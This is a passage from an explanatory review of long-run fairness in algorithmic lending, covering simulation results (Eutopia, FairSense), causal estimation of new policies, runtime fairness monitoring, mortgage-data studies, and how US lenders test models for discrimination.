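| Profit only | 7.50 ± 0.19 | 1,181 ± 110 | 4.67 |
| Profit, with a penalty on the TPR gap | 7.44 ± 0.41 | 1,087 ± 332 | 3.98 |
| Profit, with a bonus for the lower TPR | 6.71 ± 1.23 | 208 ± 1,329 | 1.23 |
| Profit, with a fixed penalty on the wealth gap | 4.91 ± 0.58 | 46.5 ± 82.1 | 1.05 |
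| Profit, with a learned penalty on the wealth gap | 1.30 ± 0.97 | 72 ± 298 | 1.06 |

### A constraint on decisions and a constraint on outcomes

The penalty on the gap in true positive rates cost the bank less than 1% of its profit and achieved very little, since the difference between wealth gaps of 1,087 and 1,181 is well within the variation between runs. The bank had to keep the gap in true positive rates within 10 percentage points, and it did so early enough that the penalty's weight fell to its minimum within 40 episodes, after which the bank was in effect maximising profit.

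The bank approved 65% of applications from each group, but men filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million. About a quarter of the men and a fifth of the women never received a loan. The share of women who received a loan in any one episode peaked early at 5–7% and then fell to about 2%.

A limit on the wealth gap is harder to satisfy permanently, because the gap tends to reopen whenever the bank stops correcting it. With the fixed penalty, the bank gave up 35% of its profit. It approved 59% of men's applications and 58% of women's, and the two groups kept applying at similar rates. Only 1% of each group never received a loan.

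The amount of reward lost depends heavily on the penalty's weight. A learned weight, adjusted like the multiplier in the previous section, swung between its minimum and maximum and cost the bank 83% of its profit. The researchers got the better result by fixing the weight at 1.87, a value they took from the training paths of the learned weights. Lear and Zhang cite 2024 work by Jin and colleagues that found traditional fairness penalties can fail when a model changes the data it learns from.

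Some of the standard deviations are larger than the means, partly because the researchers averaged each group's wealth over the 10 runs before taking the difference. A run in which men end up wealthier can therefore cancel one in which women do. For the learned penalty, this method gives a gap of 72, but the average gap within a single run was 252.

The problem is clearest with the bonus for the lower TPR. Its mean gap is only 208, but the standard deviation is 1,329, so if the results were roughly normally distributed, a single run would typically have a gap of more than 1,000. By the same calculation, the fixed wealth penalty would typically leave a gap of about 75, still far below 1,181.

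The fixed penalty closed the gap partly by slowing the growth of men's wealth. The growth ratios and final gaps imply that average wealth grew by about 1,490 for men and 320 for women under pure profit maximisation, and by roughly 770 and 740 with the fixed penalty. Women gained a great deal, but men lost more than women gained, and the bank lost too. Refusing everyone would have kept the gap at its initial 13, which is smaller than the gap under the fixed penalty.

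Part of the lost reward comes from a detail of the simulator. When the groups are equally wealthy, each has a base application rate of 2. If men have 1.6 times the average wealth and women 0.4 times, the rates are 4.4 for men and 0.5 for women, which is the minimum the formula allows. Inequality therefore raises the total base rate from 4 to 4.9, which gives the bank a reason to prefer it that is unrelated to credit risk. Total applications over the whole deployment differ in the same direction, with about 7.3 million under the TPR penalty and 6.8 million under the fixed wealth penalty.

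*Simulating Eutopia* concludes that the bank needs both an outcome constraint and a learner that models the population's response. The evidence for the learner is weaker than the evidence for the constraint. The main alternative tested, an ordinary policy-gradient method, earned only 1.09 million when trained solely for profit, slightly less than a rule that approves everyone. Soft actor-critic, which also does not model the response, earned 5.26 million with the learned wealth penalty and left a wealth gap of 8. The researchers left it out of their main comparison because it settled on almost the same cut-off under most objectives. Its result still shows that a bank in this simulator can close the gap without modelling how people respond, if it gives up about 30% of its profit.

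The outcome constraint also becomes less reliable in harsher settings. Doubling the strength of the population's response raised the average gap within a run under the learned penalty from 252 to 1,201, with a standard deviation of 1,193. Doubling the initial wealth gap instead raised the average to 673 and cut profit by 55%.

### Why Eutopia and the earlier lending simulation disagree

*Simulating Eutopia* presents its result for the TPR penalty as a reproduction of what D'Amour and colleagues found. In both simulations, the gap widens when the bank has equal true positive rates. But D'Amour and colleagues found that profit maximisation left a narrower gap than equality of opportunity, while in Eutopia the two were about equally harmful.

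The two models produce the harm in different ways. Srinivasan explains that the harm in the earlier simulation came from overlending, because defaults lowered the disadvantaged group's scores. This cannot happen in Eutopia, where a default never makes the borrower poorer. Women's wealth grew by about 360 under the TPR penalty, compared with 320 under pure profit maximisation.

The gap in Eutopia arises because men start richer and apply more often, so they get more loans even when approval rates are equal. Neither pure profit maximisation nor a limit on the TPR gap counteracts this, so their results are nearly the same. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, a group's wealth did not affect how often its members applied.

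The disagreement is therefore weak evidence about whether profit maximisation is harmful in general. Lenders have reason to worry about lending too much if default badly hurts their customers, and about equal rates that cover only current applicants if poorer customers have stopped applying.

### When do fairness and reward conflict?

The town bank from the first section shows what decides whether a patient lender will invest without a fairness rule. Suppose the first loan to a low scorer loses $c$ on average. With probability $p$ the borrower repays and becomes a customer worth $g$ a year from then on, and the bank keeps a share $s$ of that later profit. The first loan is then worth

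$$-c + s\,p\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,g.$$

If this value is positive, the bank will lend for profit even without a rule, so requiring the loan does not reduce its reward. If the value is negative, the rule reduces the bank's reward. In the original example, $c = 0.25$, $p = 0.75$, $g = 0.5$, $s = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Each of the other rows changes one feature.

| Situation | Value of the first loan |
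|---|---|
| Original example | +3.13 |
| Short horizon: $\gamma$ is 0.3 | −0.09 |
| Costly failures: a default loses 8 instead of 4 | −0.58 |
| No improvement: a borrower who repays stays in the low band | −0.25 |
| Gains go elsewhere: the bank keeps 5% of the later profit | −0.08 |

Making the bank more patient removes only the loss caused by a short horizon. If repaying a loan does not make a borrower safer, a fairness rule that requires a loan every year lowers the bank's reward by 0.25 every year, and a patient bank counts more of those years. Eutopia is close to this case, because default probabilities never change and a borrower's success benefits the bank later only by bringing more applications.

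Costly failures make the first loan more expensive and reduce the later profit from good customers. They also make experiments more expensive for a bank that doesn't know which borrowers would improve.

The bank's loss on a loan can overstate the total cost when other parties gain from it. A borrower may later move to a rival bank, or may earn more and spend it at local shops, and neither gain appears in the first lender's accounts. If the measure in *The Price of Fairness* were calculated with these other parties included, the same loan could have a price of zero. Someone would still have to persuade the bank to make the loan, for instance by guaranteeing part of it.

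## How far can simulations of long-run fairness be trusted?

A lending simulation needs a rule for how people's scores or wealth change after a repayment, a default or a refusal. Researchers mostly choose these rules themselves, and their choice can change the conclusion. D'Amour and colleagues reached a different conclusion about profit maximisation from *Simulating Eutopia*, partly because the two studies used different rules.

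Existing data usually come from one policy over one period, so they rarely show which rule is right. Lazri, Nakra and colleagues (2025) call the lack of realistic environments a significant challenge for research on systems with several decision-makers.

The ML-fairness-gym guide, *Environments*, warns that good performance in the software is in no way sufficient to certify performance in the real world. Srinivasan explains that the lending model focuses on a single feedback loop to isolate its effects, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes that the group labels are artificial. The software's developers recommend using the simulations to find patterns that researchers can then look for in real systems. A simulation can usefully show a bank that equality of opportunity can widen a credit gap, but it can't show how often this happens.

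### Trying many assumptions

If nobody knows how much a default lowers a score, a researcher can try a range of values and see whether the answer matters. She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, built software for this purpose. The user supplies a data set, a fairness measure and a list of possible values for each uncertain quantity. Some of these quantities are design choices, such as the lending rule, and others describe the environment, such as the score change after a default. The software then does the following:

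1. It simulates each combination of values repeatedly, until the estimated average unfairness is precise to within about 5%.
2. It scores each run by how far unfairness rises above its starting level, either on average or at its worst point.
3. It fits a regression to the scores and ranks the quantities by how much of the variation they explain.

The regression is

$$y = \sum_i \beta_i\,p_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j + \text{error},$$

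where $y$ is the unfairness score and $p_i$ is the value of quantity $i$. The second sum allows one quantity to matter more when another is high.

She and her colleagues applied the method to lending, opioid risk scoring and policing. The lending study used FICO scores. The opioid study examined software that scores patients' risk of addiction. Patients who are denied adequate pain relief may visit more hospitals, which raises their scores further. The policing study simulated a program that sends officers to predicted crime hotspots.

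| System | Combinations | Average unfairness, first to last step | Most influential quantity | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | Up by 3.2% | The bank's rule | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | 0.3% to 2.9% | Type of prediction model | 97% |
| Policing | 105 | 0.7% to 21.5% | Chance of discovering crime outside hotspots | 69% |

In the lending study, the profit-maximising rule led to less long-run unfairness than equality of opportunity. The simulated score drop after a default ranged from 16 to 40 points, but by itself it explained only about 1.4% of the variation. A developer who trusted this result could spend less time estimating the drop and more time choosing the rule.

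But the ranking depends on which quantities the user varies, because a quantity that stays fixed explains none of the variation, however important it is. The lending study varied the score changes after repayments and defaults, but it had no separate parameter for the harm done by a refusal. That harm can reverse the order of demographic parity and profit maximisation, as it did in the town with groups of 800 and 100 residents.

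The scoring method may also favour profit maximisation. The lending ranking used the largest increase in the gap between acceptance rates:

$$\text{score} = \max_t F_t - F_1,$$

where $F_t$ is the gap at step $t$. A bank that starts with a gap of 40 percentage points and never reduces it scores zero. A bank whose gap grows from 5 points to 15 scores 10, although it is fairer at every step. A profit-maximising bank often starts with the wider gap, so part of its advantage could come from the subtraction.

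She and colleagues say that no real-world data exist to check their simulations against. They find that their results agree with those of Liu and colleagues on lending and Ensign and colleagues on policing. This agreement is weak support, because they took the rules of their simulated environments partly from those papers. If those rules are wrong, both sets of results can be wrong in the same way.

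Testing many assumptions is quick in simple models. For lending, 135 well-chosen combinations of assumptions produced nearly the same ranking as all 768, in 24 minutes instead of 2.3 hours. But the policing simulation took almost 119 hours to run all 105 of its combinations.

### Predicting the effects of a new policy from old records

Another approach is to estimate the effects of decisions from records of past ones. The main danger is confusing the effect of a decision with the reasons for it. Suppose a job-training programme has no effect, but caseworkers send only motivated people, who are more likely to find work anyway. If 30% of participants and 60% of non-participants remain unemployed, the programme will appear to halve unemployment.

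Creager and colleagues propose representing the process as a causal graph, with an arrow for each direct influence and an equation for each variable. In lending, a person's group affects their score, the score affects the bank's decision, and the decision and repayment together affect the next score. To evaluate a new policy, the researcher replaces the equation for the bank's decision and leaves the others unchanged. This estimates what would happen if the bank adopted the policy, which can differ from the average outcome among people who received the same decision in the past.

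A graph also makes the model easier to challenge. A regulator who knows nothing about reinforcement learning can still ask why no arrow runs from a refusal to the applicant's later finances. But the arrows may be wrong, and Creager and colleagues acknowledge that causal conclusions often depend on assumptions that are hard to test.

Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, show what such an estimate requires. They consider an employment service that wants to use predicted risk to decide who receives training, and they ask how this would change the gap in long-term unemployment between women and everyone else. Let $U = 1$ if a person remains unemployed for a long time, and let $x$ stand for the person's recorded features and $d$ for the service's decision. Then

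$$P_{\text{new}}(U=1 \mid G) = \sum_{x,d} P_{\text{old}}(U=1 \mid G,x,d)\;P_{\text{old}}(x \mid G)\;P_{\text{new}}(d \mid G,x).$$

The first two factors come from past records, and the last comes from the proposed policy. The formula is valid under five assumptions:

- A person's recorded outcome is the one that the decision they received would produce under either policy.
- The records contain everything that influenced both the decisions and people's job prospects.
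- Anyone who might receive a given decision under the new policy had some chance of receiving it under the old one.
- Training remains as effective as before for people with the same features.
- The new policy doesn't change the mix of people who become unemployed.

In this invented example, training lowers the risk of long-term unemployment by 20 percentage points for everyone. Women are more likely to have care obligations, which raise the risk. Without training, 64% of women and 52% of the others would remain unemployed. An employment service can train about 40% of people and considers two ways of choosing them. One gives priority to people at high risk, roughly as the Flemish employment service does. The other concentrates on people at medium risk, as the Austrian service has proposed.

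| Who receives training | Women trained | Others trained | Long-term unemployment, women | Long-term unemployment, others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 40% | 40% | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| People at high risk | 60% | 20% | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| People at medium risk | 29% | 56% | 58% | 41% | 17 points |

Both targeted policies use the same risk prediction, so a fairness test of the prediction alone would not distinguish them. Zezulka and Genin also cite Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), who found that a predictor that satisfies equalized odds in training will almost certainly violate it once decisions depend on its predictions, because those decisions change the outcomes.

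The assumptions limit how useful this method is to a bank. The third assumption fails if the bank has never lent to anyone below its cut-off. The fifth rules out any effect of lending decisions on later applicants, which most of the lending simulations were built to study. Zezulka and Genin admit that the fifth assumption is strictly false for the employment service too, but hope the effect is small because far more people are employed than unemployed. The formula is therefore better suited to predicting a policy's first effects than its effects after twenty years.

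### Monitoring a system in use

A decision-maker can also measure the gap while the system runs. The difficulty is that the population changes between observations, so an average of all past scores is out of date. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* proposes a program that corrects for this. For each application, the monitor records the person's group, their score, the bank's decision and whether they repaid. Someone must also tell it how much each of these events changes the group's mean score. If that change is $\Delta_r$ at observation $r$, the estimate of the mean at observation $t$ is

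$$\hat\mu_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\Big(x_s - \sum_{r<s}\Delta_r\Big) + \sum_{s<t}\Delta_s.$$

Suppose a group has ten members, and each repaid loan adds one point to the borrower's score and therefore 0.1 to the group's mean. Three randomly chosen applicants have scores of 6, 5 and 7, and all of them repay. The monitor subtracts earlier changes in the mean from each score to get 6, 4.9 and 6.8, then averages these to estimate an original mean of 5.9. It adds back the 0.2 from the first two repayments to estimate a mean of 6.1 at the time of the third application.

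Three applicants are far too few for a reliable answer, so the monitor also reports a margin of error. With scores from 0 to 10 and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives a one-point margin for the gap between two groups after about 3,500 applications from each. The monitor doesn't require access to the bank's policy, so an outside watchdog could run it if the bank shared the records.

The researchers tested the monitor on runs of ML-fairness-gym, where its estimates matched the true gap. Scores in these runs changed according to the rule they had given the monitor, but real scores also change for other reasons. If a factory closure lowers everyone's score by one point halfway through the observations, the final estimate will have fallen by only half a point, because the monitor weights old and new observations equally. The method also assumes that each repayment or default is known before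 the next application.

She and her colleagues suggest using data from a deployed system to correct the simulation used to plan it. If scores fall faster after defaults than the simulation assumed, the designers can correct that assumption and rerun the analysis. This could gradually replace guesses with measurements, although it would miss harm that the system doesn't record, such as a refused applicant turning to an expensive lender.

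### What the real data contain

Researchers who study long-run fairness often say they use real data, but the data may cover only part of the process. In *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, Zhang and Hosoi (2024) combined two sets of American mortgage records. Public records of applications include race but omit credit scores and late payments. Records from Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, show monthly payments. Zhang and Hosoi used four features found in both sources to predict how likely each applicant was to pay late.

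| Part of the study | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Applicants' race and loan details | Observed, Massachusetts, 2021 |
| Late payments by other borrowers | Observed, Massachusetts, loans from early 2017 |
| Each applicant's risk of paying late | Predicted |
| Effect of one payment on the next | Assumed |
| Twenty rounds of lending | Simulated |

The assumed rule raises an approved borrower's chance of paying on time by $k$ after a timely payment and lowers it by $ck$ after a late one. For a borrower whose current chance is $\rho$, the expected change is

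$$k\rho - ck(1-\rho) = k\,\big[(1+c)\rho - c\,\big].$$

Borrowers with a higher $\rho$ gain more. At $c = 2$, a borrower with $\rho = 0.90$ gains $0.70k$ on average and one with $\rho = 0.75$ gains $0.25k$. The predicted values of $\rho$ were higher for White applicants than for Black applicants across the whole distribution. Zhang and Hosoi prove that in this situation no shared cut-off can narrow the gap in the next round, provided nobody reaches a probability of 0 or 1.

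They therefore propose reducing the penalty $c$, for example by making a single late payment less damaging to a credit score. If $c$ falls from 2 to 1, the two borrowers gain $0.80k$ and $0.50k$, so the gap between them grows more slowly. This result follows from the assumed rule and is not tested against the mortgage records.

The study's observed data also have limits. Fannie Mae's records cover only people who received mortgages, so selective labels affect the predictions for refused applicants. The researchers also used single late payments in place of defaults, because their data contained too few defaults. They expect their sample to understate the racial gap in risk, because many people who can't afford a mortgage never apply.

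### What lenders test

For decades, American lenders have tested their models for discrimination. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about this work for *The Fair Lending Model*. Lenders check whether a model uses race or sex directly or through a close substitute. For high-risk models, they also compare results between groups. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's acceptance rate divided by the other's. In the town's first January, the ratio was $40/65 \approx 0.62$.

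If the gap is too large, many lenders look for another model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. *The Fair Lending Model* reports that most participants did this by removing one input at a time and retraining. A few described generating thousands of models and choosing the fairest among those within 1–2% of the best performance. Some modelling teams refused to accept any loss of performance.

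None of these tests requires a lender to find out what happens to people after a loan or a refusal. A model could pass all of them while its loans were lowering a group's credit scores. One institution compared its predictions with each group's past default rates, and considered a model low-risk if it didn't make the disparities worse. But past default rates can result from bad lending. If reckless loans have raised a group's default rate from 10% to 15%, a new model that predicts 15% will look acceptable.

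These lenders would also find it hard to adopt many of the simulated policies, because those policies treat people with the same record differently depending on their group. Interview participants generally believed that the law forbids them to use demographic data to build models, and many firms keep such data from their model builders.

The participants said regulators' examinations were the main reason for their fairness work, so tests of long-run effects would probably spread faster if examiners asked for them. But regulation is currently moving in the other direction. After the interviews, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed liability for unintended disparities from its main fair-lending regulation, although courts have consistently found that the underlying law prohibits them.

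### Questions to ask about a long-run claim

- What is the state? A model that tracks only credit scores can't detect a change in wealth or in people's willingness to apply.
- Who responds to the decisions? Borrowers may change their behaviour, refused applicants may leave, and rival banks may take the customers who improve.
- What happens after a refusal? If the model assumes that nothing happens, check whether a modest penalty would change which policy looks best.
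- Which measure of welfare does the claim use? Loans received, credit scores and wealth can rank the same policies differently, and a gap can close because the better-off group loses.
- What is the horizon? Find out how long one round would last in reality, and how each group fares before the final round.
- How sensitive is the result? Repeating a simulation with new random numbers measures only the effect of chance, so look for runs that change the rules for how people respond.
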